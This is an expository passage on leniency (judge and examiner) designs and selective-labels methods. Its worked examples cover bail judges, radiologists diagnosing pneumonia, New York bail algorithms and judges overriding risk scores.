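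Decisions made under opposing pressures would reveal more. Suppose that newspapers attack lenient judges in some months and harsh judges in others, and that the kinds of defendant coming to court do not change. If judges release 40% of defendants when the press attacks leniency and 65% when it attacks harshness, the same arithmetic as in the data-sharing example shows that, by their own values, they would release at least 40% of the defendants and detain at least 35%. This inference would fail if some judges did the opposite of what the press demanded, or if the attacks changed judges' minds about the risks.

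## Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

We cannot separate a judge's values from fear of blame using only that judge's record of decisions. But most courts have several judges, and where a rota assigns the cases, lasting differences between their decisions must come from the judges themselves. These differences can be large. In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey reported that the most severe judge in their study imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%, although defendants were assigned to them at random.

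*Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) describes that study and counts at least 136 others that use such differences to estimate the effects of a decision. Most of these studies, called leniency designs, estimate what a decision does to people, such as how detention affects later employment, rather than what the decision-maker values. But they rely on assumptions about how decision-makers differ from one another. If those assumptions are wrong, a strict judge may differ from a lenient one in more than having a lower threshold.

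### An example with two judges

Suppose a researcher wants to know how release affects employment. A rota sends 1,000 defendants to a lenient judge, who releases 800, and 1,000 to a strict judge, who releases 600. A year later, 400 of the lenient judge's defendants and 360 of the strict judge's have jobs.

Comparing released defendants with detained ones exaggerates the effect of release on employment, because both judges tended to release people who already had better job prospects. Suppose 680 of the 1,400 released defendants have jobs (49%), but only 80 of the 600 detained ones do (13%). The effect of release is smaller than this gap of 35 percentage points.

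A leniency design compares the judges instead. It divides the difference in employment by the difference in release rates:

(0.40 − 0.36) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.20.

These groups would produce the totals in the example:

| Defendants | Share | Employed if released | Employed if detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges would release | 60% | 50% | unknown |
| Only the lenient judge would release | 20% | 40% | 20% |
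| Both judges would detain | 20% | unknown | 10% |

The 20-point estimate is the effect of release on the middle group, whom economists call compliers. The other 80% would get the same decision whichever judge they drew, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of release on them. Comparing the strictest and most lenient fifths of New York's judges would measure the effect on roughly 22 defendants in every 100, which is the gap between the two groups of judges' release rates.

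### When there are many judges

With more judges, researchers give each case a leniency score. Let x_i be 1 if the judge released defendant i and 0 otherwise, and let n be the number of cases this judge heard. The score is the judge's release rate in all the other cases:

Z_i = (sum of x over the judge's other cases) / (n − 1).

Estimation then takes two stages. The first predicts each defendant's release from Z_i, and the second relates the outcome y_i to that prediction. Because the prediction varies only with the judge's leniency, it leaves out the defendant's own prospects. The resulting estimate is

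β = Cov(y, Z) / Cov(x, Z),

which is the many-judge version of 0.04 divided by 0.20.

The score omits the case at hand because a decision should not help to predict itself. If every judge heard only one case and the score included it, the "lenient" judges would be those who had released their one defendant, and the estimate would return to the misleading 35 points. A smaller bias of the same kind remains when judges have a few dozen cases each. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that this bias is roughly the bias of the naive comparison divided by the F statistic, a measure of how strongly the judges' identities predict their decisions. In the example, the naive comparison is 15 points too high, so an F of 10 would leave an error of about 1.5 points.

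Leaving out the case becomes harder when a rota assigns cases at random only within a courtroom and period. Researchers must then compare each judge with the colleagues who could have received the same case, usually by subtracting the court's average release rate. Suppose a court has two judges with five cases each, and one decision changes from detention to release. If the score includes that case, the judge's own rate rises by 0.20 and the court's average by 0.10, so the judge's leniency relative to the court rises by 0.10. The older jackknife estimator, JIVE, removes the case from the judge's rate but not from the court's average, so the judge's relative leniency falls by 0.10, which creates a bias in the opposite direction.

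The unbiased jackknife estimator, UJIVE, leaves each case out of both the estimate of its judge's leniency and the adjustment for controls. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend it whenever there are many decision-makers or many courts and periods to control for. If a judge receives a shift of cases at once, researchers should leave out the whole shift, because those cases may resemble each other.

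Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show the difference using 32,514 first-time patent applications by US startups, which the patent office assigns almost at random to examiners within each specialist unit. They estimated how winning a first patent affects a startup's chance of applying for another. The naive comparison gave an increase of 23.4 percentage points. Ordinary two-stage estimation barely changed this, giving 23.2, while UJIVE gave 17.3. The standard error was 5.5 points for UJIVE and 1.6 for two-stage estimation, so the gap between their estimates could be chance, although the smaller standard error was a product of the bias in two-stage estimation.

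With many judges, the estimate averages the effects for every pair of judges, weighting each pair by the square of the difference in their leniency. If three judges with equal caseloads release 60%, 70% and 80% of defendants, each neighbouring pair gets a sixth of the weight, and the pair made up of the strictest and most lenient judges gets two thirds.

### What the design assumes

Random assignment is the easiest assumption to check, as Rambachan and Ludwig did for New York. Two further assumptions concern what judges do.

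Instrument exclusion is the assumption that the judge assigned to a defendant affects the outcome only through the decision under study. Chyn and colleagues give the example of a bail judge who also decides whether the defendant gets a court-appointed lawyer. If lenient judges appoint more lawyers, and lawyers help their clients avoid conviction, the estimated effect of release on conviction will include the effect of the lawyers.

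Monotonicity is the assumption that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would release. Equivalently, all judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for release.

If monotonicity fails, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the lenient judge would release 25% of defendants whom the strict judge would detain, while the strict judge would release 5% whom the lenient judge would detain. Their release rates still differ by 20 points. If release raises employment by 4 points in the larger group and by 30 points in the smaller one, the design gives

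(0.25 × 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.30) / 0.20 = −0.025.

The researcher would conclude that release costs people their jobs, although it helps everyone whose treatment depends on the judge.

Monotonicity would also let us read leniency as a threshold. If judges rank defendants identically, a low release rate means a low threshold, whatever the reason for it. If they rank defendants differently, the release rate also reflects what each judge notices and how well they interpret it.

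Decision-makers may rank the same cases differently for several reasons. Patent examiners, for example, may weigh usefulness, novelty and obviousness differently. Some decision-makers also make more mistakes than others. Incentives can change the ranking too. A judge who fears bad press may be harsh with people accused of violence and lenient with shoplifters, while a colleague who worries about a crowded court calendar treats the two alike, so neither judge is stricter on every case.

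The design can still work when judges disagree somewhat. A weaker condition, average monotonicity, requires only that for each defendant, the judges who would order release are on average more lenient than those who would order detention. One judge can then be unusually harsh on a particular defendant as long as the overall pattern holds. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Henrik Sigstad of courts where several judges decide the same case, so their disagreements can be observed. Sigstad found that judges often violate strict monotonicity, but not badly enough to bias leniency estimates much. The violations are therefore less of a problem for estimating effects than for interpreting an individual judge's release rate.

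### Testing for a common ranking

Researchers rarely see two judges decide the same case, so they need indirect tests of whether judges rank defendants the same way. The best known comes from *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (2023) by Brigham Frandsen, Lars Lefgren and Emily Leslie. If two judges both release 70% of defendants and rank them identically, they would release the same people if they saw the same cases, so their defendants should have the same outcomes on average. If 40% of one judge's defendants later have jobs and only 36% of the other's do, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, then either the judges rank defendants differently or another of the test's assumptions is false.

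The test also applies to judges whose leniency differs only slightly. Suppose one judge releases 70% of defendants and another releases 72%. Under monotonicity, they disagree about only 2% of defendants, so even if release gave all of them a job, the employment rates of the two judges' defendants could differ by at most 2 percentage points. A larger difference would imply an impossibly large effect of release on employment.

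The test can fail because the judges rank defendants differently, affect employment in some other way, or received different kinds of defendants, and the result does not show which. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that the proof behind the test assumes a limited number of judges, and that the test needs outcomes with a known range, which excludes outcomes such as a firm's profits. The test can also reject a design that satisfies average monotonicity and would give a sensible estimate.

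They propose a test of the weaker condition. The same two-stage method can estimate the share of compliers who have some characteristic, such as a previous conviction. An estimate below 0 or above 1 would suggest that some defendants count negatively in the average. However, the test will probably detect only severe violations, because the people who count negatively must be both numerous and unusual to push the estimate out of range.

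### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2023) found a setting where the assumption of a common ranking fails badly. They studied pneumonia diagnoses by radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, at the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans.

The data cover 4,663,840 chest X-rays from emergency departments between October 1999 and September 2015, read by 3,199 radiologists. An X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call. Chan and colleagues compared radiologists working at the same location, adjusting for the hour, the day of the week and the month. They counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one between 12 hours and 10 days after the X-ray. They could not observe false alarms in the same way, because once patients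 have taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia.

Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%.

If all radiologists ranked X-rays identically, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. Each extra diagnosis would either catch a real case, which removes one miss, or be a false alarm, which leaves the number of misses unchanged. So for every 100 extra diagnoses, the number of misses should fall by between 0 and 100, but Chan and colleagues found that it rose by 29.

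The more plausible explanation for this result is that the radiologists who diagnose more pneumonia are worse at telling who has it. Read as an ordinary leniency estimate, the result would mean that diagnosing and treating pneumonia causes people to return with untreated pneumonia. If assignment is as good as random, the result is incompatible even with average monotonicity.

Radiologists with high diagnosis rates might instead have received sicker patients. Chan and colleagues checked 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders, and found small imbalances across the full sample. In 44 of the 104 local units, patients' ages were well balanced between radiologists and the other imbalances were negligible. In those units, misses rose by 34 for every 100 extra diagnoses. None of the 1,024 combinations of controls they tried brought the figure close to zero.

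The data nevertheless passed the informal checks that many leniency studies rely on. In those checks, researchers group patients by recorded characteristics, such as age, and confirm that the generally lenient decision-makers are more lenient within each group. The radiologists disagreed mainly about who had pneumonia, which no one could have recorded beforehand. Judges may likewise disagree about something that is never recorded.

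### Separating skill from preferences

Chan and colleagues define skill as the accuracy of the signal a radiologist gets from an X-ray, and preferences as the weights that turn that signal into a decision. When patients are randomly assigned, diagnosis and miss rates are sometimes enough to rank two radiologists by skill. If one diagnoses more patients and also misses more cases, that radiologist must be less skilled, provided that skill can be ranked at all. If one diagnoses slightly more and misses slightly fewer, the two could be equally skilled with different thresholds, or they could differ in both skill and threshold. This is why the published version describes skill and preferences as partially identified.

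Putting a number on each radiologist's preferences takes a more specific model. Every patient has an underlying severity, which follows a bell curve across patients, and has pneumonia if it exceeds a cutoff ν. The radiologist sees a signal that also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of α with severity. A perfect radiologist would have an α of 1. A missed case costs the radiologist β times as much as a false alarm. The radiologist diagnoses pneumonia when its probability, given the signal, exceeds

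1 / (1 + β).

This is the same threshold as the bail judge's, with needless treatment in place of needless detention. In terms of the signal, the radiologist diagnoses everyone above

τ = [ν − √(1 − α²) Φ⁻¹(β/(1 + β))] / α,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. Skill appears in the formula alongside preferences, so two radiologists with the same values can have different diagnosis rates.

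On average, Chan and colleagues estimate, a missed case costs radiologists 6.71 times as much as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at a 13% chance of pneumonia. Their estimates of α range from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th, and they estimate that 5.1% of patients at risk have pneumonia. Putting these figures into the model gives the following results for two radiologists who both have a β of 6.71:

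| Per 100 patients at risk | Less skilled (α = 0.76) | More skilled (α = 0.93) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with pneumonia | 11.8 | 9.5 |
| Real cases caught | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| False alarms | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Real cases missed | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both radiologists weigh misses heavily enough to diagnose any patient above a 13% risk. The less skilled one diagnoses more patients because a blurrier signal leaves more of them above that threshold. A researcher who assumed that both had the average skill, 0.85, would infer from their diagnosis rates a β of 7.5 for the less skilled radiologist and 5.2 for the more skilled one, even though the two radiologists have identical values.

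To avoid this error, the model uses miss rates as well as diagnosis rates. Random assignment helps to estimate the overall share of patients who have pneumonia. Combined with that share, the two rates show how many real cases each radiologist catches and how many false alarms they raise. Only one value of α can produce a given combination of real cases caught and false alarms. Once α is known, the diagnosis rate determines β. At a β of 6.71, the patients whom the radiologist only just decides to diagnose include 6.71 healthy people for each one who is ill.

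However, the log contains only totals, so the model's estimates for those last patients depend on the assumed bell curves. The figure of 6.71 also depends on those curves, although some pairs of radiologists can be ranked by skill without them.

Preferences vary less than skill in these estimates, with β ranging from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th. If every radiologist had average skill, diagnosis rates would vary 39% less and miss rates 78% less. Giving everyone average preferences instead would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% but not significantly affect miss rates.

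Chan and colleagues suggest that measured skill may partly reflect effort, because more skilled radiologists tended to be older, to read more chest X-rays and to spend longer on each report. Incentives could therefore affect the skill estimates. If a hospital paid radiologists by the scan and they hurried, their signals would become less accurate, and the change would appear in the model as lower skill (α) even though pay had caused it.

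### Fear that counts as a preference

Other incentives enter the model through β. Chan and colleagues say that their "preferences" may come from the radiologist's own values, external incentives, or mistaken beliefs about the radiologist's own skill. If radiologists' own values were 4 to 1, fear of being sued over a miss could account for the remaining 2.71 in β. Separating skill from preferences removes one explanation for a high diagnosis rate, but it does not show how much of β comes from values and how much from incentives.

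For some purposes the division does not matter. To measure how much harm a badly placed threshold causes, a health system needs only the threshold and a standard to compare it with. But Chan and colleagues point out that the right remedy depends on what explains the estimates.

Chan and colleagues used their model to compare possible reforms, counting a missed case as 6.71 times as bad for society as a false alarm, which is the radiologists' own average. By this measure, imposing one fixed threshold on everyone would do harm because less skilled radiologists would miss more cases. Combining two radiologists' signals would close up to 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis. But if the 6.71 partly reflects fear of lawsuits, the calculation counts protection from lawsuits as a benefit to patients.

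Raising the skill of the weakest quarter of radiologists remained better than a fixed threshold at every social weight from 5.60 to 7.91. A fixed threshold was better only if society's weight was very different from the radiologists'. So the case for training over uniform rules is fairly robust to a small shared incentive, but could fail if a large one had pulled every radiologist's threshold away from what society wants.

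### Why shared incentives disappear

Comparing colleagues cannot reveal an incentive that affects them all equally. If each judge's implied ratio is again v + b, the judge's own values plus blame, then for two judges in the same court,

(v₁ + b) − (v₂ + b) = v₁ − v₂.

Subtracting one judge's implied ratio from the other's cancels the blame they share. With values of 4 and 2 and a shared blame b of 5, the implied ratios are 9 and 7. The difference of 2 correctly describes how the judges' values differ, but it would be the same if b were 0 or 50.

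Leniency designs subtract a court's average release rate in each period. This deliberately removes the influence of everything the court's judges have in common during that period, including the local newspaper, the state's election rules and the chief judge's temper. Doing so makes sense for estimating the effect of release, because courts also differ in the defendants they receive. Comparing courts would bring the shared incentives back, but without random assignment it would be hard to distinguish their effects from differences in the cases.

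Shared blame also makes judges look more alike. It lowers the thresholds of the two judges in the example from 0.20 and 0.33 to 0.10 and 0.125. Without it, they would disagree about everyone between 0.20 and 0.33. An observer who saw only the small remaining difference might conclude that the judges agree on what the law requires, when they hold quite different views and fear the same bad publicity. Agreement among colleagues is therefore weak evidence of their intended preferences.

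The radiologists' average of 6.71 has the opposite problem. It measures the level of their preferences rather than a difference between colleagues, so the full effect of a shared fear of lawsuits remains in the average.

### When colleagues face different incentives

Comparisons are more useful if judges in the same court face different incentives. One judge may face an election in November while a colleague has four years left in office, or one may have a permanent post while another has a contract up for renewal.

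Comparing judges at a single moment is still risky, because judges with permanent posts may differ from the others in more than job security, and any of these differences could cause a gap in leniency. Judges with permanent posts are often older and may be more skilled, as the older radiologists were. They may also have kept their posts because their values suited whoever reappointed them.

It is better to follow the same judges as their incentives change. Suppose judge A has an election next year and judge B does not, and a researcher can estimate these implied ratios:

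| | Ordinary year | Year of A's election |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7 | 9 |
| Judge B | 6 | 6.5 |

Judge A's ratio rises by 2 and judge B's by 0.5. If judge B's rise comes from something that affects both judges equally, such as heavier crime coverage, the election accounts for the remaining 1.5 of judge A's rise. Comparing each judge with their own earlier decisions removes stable differences in values, and subtracting one judge's rise from the other's removes changes they share.

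This works only if the election leaves A's values and beliefs about risk unchanged, and if nothing else happens to A alone. The election date should follow a regular schedule, not the judge's choice. The court must also keep assigning cases by the usual rota, since it might otherwise steer notorious ones away from a judge who is campaigning. Researchers can check the assignment by testing whether A's defendants look different in the election year.

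Even then, the remaining 7.5 in judge A's ratio combines A's values with every pressure present in ordinary years. A judge in a final term, who cannot run again, comes closer to having no electoral incentive but can still fear criticism in the newspapers.

Changes in incentives could also make estimates like the radiologists' depend less on bell curves. Chan and colleagues note that observing the same person under different incentives, with skill held fixed, would reveal more of the trade-offs available to that person. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses 9% of patients and misses 0.8%, and after liability for misses increases, diagnoses 11% and misses 0.6%. Of the 2 additional percentage points diagnosed, 0.2 are real cases and 1.8 are false alarms, or nine false alarms for each additional case caught. Since each additional case caught brings more false alarms than the one before, the radiologist's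 β must have been at most 9 before the change and at least 9 after it.

These limits hold without any assumption about the shape of any curve, as long as the radiologist reads X-rays equally accurately under both rules. That condition could fail if a radiologist who fears a lawsuit also looks at the X-ray for longer.

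## Estimating what would have happened under other decisions

The radiologists' records included many of their missed cases, but a bail log has no outcomes for the people judges detained. Counterfactual evaluation uses old cases to work out how a different decision rule would have performed, so researchers have to estimate these missing outcomes.

### Why released defendants mislead

Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. In the courtroom, 40 are hostile and 60 are calm, but the log does not record this. If released, half of the hostile defendants and a tenth of the calm ones would miss court. The judge detains the hostile defendants and releases the calm ones. Six of the 60 released defendants then miss court, so a model trained on their outcomes predicts a 10% risk for anyone with this age, charge and record. The true risk across all 100 is 26%. A court that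 released everyone with a predicted risk below 15% would release the whole group, and 26 would miss court instead of the predicted 10.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) distinguishes two probabilities. The court wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a defendant with recorded characteristics X would miss court. The model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the same chance among defendants a judge released.

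The model can also overestimate risk. Suppose hostile defendants would miss court only 5% of the time, and the judge detains them because releasing them would make worse headlines if anything went wrong. The true risk for the group is then 8%, and the model's 10% is too high. The direction of the error depends on why the judge detains people, which the log does not record.

Even a log that contains everything the judge saw can lack outcomes for some kinds of defendant, because judges never release them. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder or for an alleged violation of a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release. Fear of blame can also lead judges to detain every defendant of a certain kind. A model will still produce a risk estimate for these defendants, but only by extending patterns it found in other defendants.

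### Imputation and weighting

The simplest correction is imputation, which assumes that detained defendants would have missed court as often as released defendants with similar records. Let a(x) be 1 if the rule under evaluation would release someone with recorded characteristics x, and 0 if not. Let m(x) be the estimated share of such people who miss court after release. For n defendants, the estimated number of missed court dates per defendant is

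(1/n) Σ a(x_i) m(x_i).

Inverse-propensity weighting does without a model of outcomes. Instead, each released defendant stands in for similar people whom the judges detained. Let z_i be 1 if the judge released defendant i and 0 otherwise, let y_i be 1 if a released defendant missed court, and let e(x) be the chance that judges release someone with characteristics x. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ a(x_i) z_i y_i / e(x_i).

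If judges release a quarter of some group, each released member counts four times. When releases are rare, the estimate becomes very noisy, because at a release rate of 1%, one missed court date counts as 100. If judges release no one in the group, there are no outcomes to weight, so the formula can't produce an estimate.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods:

(1/n) Σ a(x_i) [m(x_i) + z_i (y_i − m(x_i)) / e(x_i)].

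The doubly robust estimator starts with the imputed rate and corrects it using the imputation's errors for released defendants. It is right on average if either the outcome model, m, or the model of the probability of release, e, is correct. For example, take 100 defendants with identical records. The judges release 50 of them, and 10 of those miss court. We want to know how many would have missed court if the judges had released all 100.

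| Assumed rate of missing court, m | Assumed chance of release, e | Estimated missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (right) | 50% (right) | 20 |
| 10% (wrong) | 50% (right) | 20 |
| 20% (right) | 25% (wrong) | 20 |
| 10% (wrong) | 25% (wrong) | 30 |

However, all three methods assume that released and detained people with the same record would have missed court at the same rate. If the judges had useful private information, and half of the 50 detained defendants would have missed court, the true number would be 35. The doubly robust estimate would still be 20, even if m and e were both estimated perfectly from the log.

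### Starting from the most lenient judge

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by the five researchers who also wrote the New York bail study, introduced a method called contraction. Contraction avoids the missing outcomes by considering only rules that detain more people than a lenient judge did.

Suppose a lenient judge hears these ten cases and an algorithm predicts each defendant's risk:

| Defendant | Predicted risk | Lenient judge's decision | Missed court? |
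|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | release | yes |
| B | 60% | detain | unknown |
| C | 50% | release | yes |
| D | 40% | release | no |
| E | 30% | release | yes |
| F | 25% | detain | unknown |
| G | 20% | release | no |
| H | 15% | release | no |
| I | 10% | release | no |
| J | 5% | release | no |

The judge releases eight people, and three of them miss court. A stricter colleague, who gets a comparable mix of cases from the same rota, releases six out of ten and sees two missed court dates.

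To compare the algorithm with the stricter judge, we start with the eight people the lenient judge released and detain the two with the highest predicted risk, A and C. Of the six still released, only E misses court. The algorithm therefore results in one missed court date at a release rate of 60%, compared with two for the stricter judge. We know whether each of the six missed court because the lenient judge released them all.

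Detaining anyone tends to reduce missed court dates, so it also helps to compare the stricter judge's decisions with random detention. Detaining two of the eight at random would leave 2.25 missed court dates on average, slightly more than the stricter judge's decisions left.

Contraction can't evaluate a rule that releases more than 80% of defendants. It also tests the algorithm combined with the lenient judge, not the algorithm alone. On its own, the algorithm would have released the six people with the lowest predicted risk, including F but not D. If F would have missed court, the algorithm would have had two missed court dates, the same as the stricter judge. The comparison could therefore make the algorithm look better than it is if lenient judges are unusually good at spotting people like F. Kleinberg and colleagues reported evidence against this possibility in New York.

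### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues began with 1,460,462 New York City cases and kept the 758,027 that involved a decision about pretrial release. They reserved 203,338 of these for a final test, trained their algorithm on 443,751 and evaluated it on 110,938. The algorithm predicts missed court dates from the characteristics in the log by adding together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The detailed figures below come from the 2017 working paper, whose main results differ from those published in 2018 by about 0.1 percentage points.

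Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those they released missed court. The judges may have failed to recognise the risk, or they may have recognised it and thought detention was worse.

Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency to distinguish these explanations. If judges rank defendants by risk and differ only in their thresholds, a stricter judge should detain the riskiest people whom a lenient judge would release. The release rate of the second most lenient fifth of judges was 6.6 percentage points lower than that of the most lenient fifth. All the additional detainees could have come from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% did.

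Those extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. By the contraction estimate, detaining people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by raising the detention rate 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6. Judges in the four stricter fifths, taken together, detained 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. The algorithm could have matched that reduction with a 6.3-point increase in detention, or reduced missed court dates by 32.9% with the same 13.0-point increase.

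These results rule out one simple account of the judges' incentives, in which fear of blame makes every bad release worse for the judge by the same amount. That fear would leave a judge's ranking of defendants unchanged, so stricter judges would detain the riskiest people first, which New York's judges did not do.

The study's best-known figures come from a larger change, in which the algorithm makes every decision. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that this could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% at the judges' own release rate, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. These simulations release people whom judges detained, so contraction isn't enough and the estimates rely on imputation. Kleinberg and colleagues report similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see and the algorithm couldn't.

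### Goals the algorithm leaves out

An algorithm that predicts missed court dates could outperform judges on that measure by sacrificing another goal judges care about. Kleinberg and colleagues call such goals omitted payoffs and looked for two kinds.

The first was racial equity, and they found that a suitably designed rule could reduce missed court dates, detention and racial disparities at the same time. The second was greater concern about some crimes than others. Releasing people based on their predicted risk of missing court also reduced every category of new crime, including violent crime. An algorithm trained to predict the most serious violent crimes could have reduced murders, rapes and robberies by 57.3% without detaining more people.

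They also repeated the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, counting both missed court dates and new crimes. The algorithm reduced the combined rate of these outcomes by 18.8% at the same release rate, or reduced detention by 24.5% at the same combined rate.

Omitted payoffs can also include personal consequences for the decision-maker. Suppose a judge considers a missed court date twice as bad as a needless detention. If the defendant is accused of violence, the judge also fears being blamed for a missed date, and that blame is as bad for the judge as five needless detentions. The judge therefore detains a shoplifter only if the risk of missing court is above 1/3, but detains someone accused of assault if it is above 1/8. The judge releases a shoplifter with a 30% risk and detains an alleged attacker with a 15% risk. An algorithm that ranked defendants by this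 risk would do the reverse, so the judge would appear to have ranked the two wrongly, even though both of the judge's risk estimates were accurate.

The results for violent crime make this explanation of the New York findings less likely. If judges were detaining people mainly to avoid the violent crimes that reach newspapers, the algorithm should have struggled to reduce those crimes further. But judges may worry more about which releases would be hard to defend afterwards than about how many crimes occur. For example, releasing a man with a record of beating his girlfriend looks reckless in hindsight, whatever his statistical risk. Researchers can't use data on crimes to test whether judges are concerned about criticism.

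Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law gives judges an unusually narrow task. They warn against applying the same reasoning to sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse. Even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than a sentencing judge, that would not show that the judge's sentences were mistaken.

### Bounds and extrapolation

If imputation seems too optimistic, researchers can ask how much the log reveals without assuming that released and detained defendants are alike. Suppose four judges receive equal numbers of comparable cases:

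| Judge's release rate | Share of released defendants who miss court | Missed court dates per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6.0 |
| 70% | 12% | 8.4 |
| 80% | 14% | 11.2 |
| 90% | 16% | 14.4 |

Together, the judges release 75 of every 100 defendants, and 10 of those released miss a court date. If the judges had released everyone, between 10 and 35 would have missed one, depending on how many of the other 25 did. The most lenient judge's cases give a narrower range of 14.4 to 24.4, because that judge detains only 10 defendants in 100 and so leaves fewer outcomes unknown. This range applies to all the judges' cases because the rota gives them a similar mix of defendants.

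*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea for training and evaluating models. A person whose outcome is missing under one decision-maker might have had a recorded outcome under another. The paper uses this to work out which error rates can be determined from the data.

Extrapolation produces a single number. In the table, the share who miss court rises by 2 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the release rate. If the pattern continued, 18% of defendants would miss court under a judge who released everyone. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used this method in research on bail. It requires the pattern to continue beyond the most lenient judge, but it does not require judges to rank defendants identically, which leniency designs usually require.

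The 18% figure implies that 36% of the last ten defendants would miss court. If even lenient judges consider these defendants hopeless cases, perhaps 80% would miss court, and the total would be 22.4%. If the judges are detaining them only because of the charges against them, the total would be below 18%. The four observed points fit a straight line perfectly in either case.

Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between bounds and a single estimate. Suppose detained defendants, if released, would miss court γ times as often as released defendants with similar records. An analyst considering a new rule can then calculate how large γ would have to be to reverse the conclusion that the rule is an improvement. If the rule detains ten people with a known failure rate of 30% and releases ten detainees with an imputed rate of 10%, it prevents 3 missed court dates and causes γ, so it is an improvement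 as long as γ is below 3. People who know the court can then argue about whether judges' private information is good enough that the defendants they detain would miss court three times as often as their records predict.

### When judges override an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues applied extrapolation to a court where judges already received advice from an algorithm. From 2016 until early 2020, the city used the version of the algorithm they studied. It gave each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges often disregarded the recommendation.

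A judge can override an algorithm because the judge prefers a different release rate or because the judge disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Their measure is

ΔM = M_judge − M_algorithm,

where each M is the share of released defendants who miss court or get arrested again. If 16% of the defendants whom a judge releases do so, and the algorithm would have had a rate of 14% while releasing just as many people, ΔM is 2 percentage points. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but has a lower threshold, gets a ΔM of zero.

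The log gives M_judge directly. The algorithm's rate is harder to estimate, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. Angelova and colleagues therefore took all defendants with scores at or below a given cutoff and extrapolated their misconduct rate across judges towards full release. They repeated this for a range of cutoffs to cover the judges' different release rates.

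On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding it at random.

The 90% figure depends heavily on extrapolation. When Angelova and colleagues used only the best and worst possible outcomes for detained defendants, they could only place the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm between 0% and 98%. Their results were similar to the 90% figure when they extrapolated with straight or locally fitted lines, and when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and placed bounds on the rest. These checks make the finding more credible, but they all still rely on the pattern among observed judges.

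The more and less successful judges had similar release rates, political affiliations and years of experience, but the more successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the more successful judges said they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances when setting bail, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

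Fear of blame could explain these results only if it varied with the case or with recent events, because comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate removes the effect of a fear that applies equally to every release. Angelova and colleagues found that the less successful judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The effect was strongest for defendants who resembled people arrested for such offences, and misconduct rates did not detectably change.

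Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. A judge might also behave this way after being reminded of what happens when a release goes wrong. Both explanations predict more detentions and no improvement in accuracy, so we cannot tell from the log whether the judge held a mistaken belief or was sensibly trying to avoid criticism.

Court staff may have faced similar pressures. Pretrial officers, who prepared the reports for judges, could recommend overriding the algorithm with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases and nearly always recommended detention. The algorithm's errors may mostly have been missed signs of danger, or officers may have seen little personal benefit in arguing for someone's release.

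Angelova and colleagues tried several other definitions of misconduct, including one weighted by its cost to society, and repeated the analysis separately by defendants' race, age, education and charge severity. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that judges were simply pursuing another stable goal. The researchers acknowledge that if judges did have aims the law does not permit, the results would still show that these judges performed poorly by the legal standard, but not that bad predictions were the only reason.

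### Comparing a rule with every alternative

An institution may want to know whether any available rule would be better than its current one. The answer can matter legally in the United States, where an employer's hiring procedure can be unlawful if another procedure would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies how to answer this question when some outcomes are missing.

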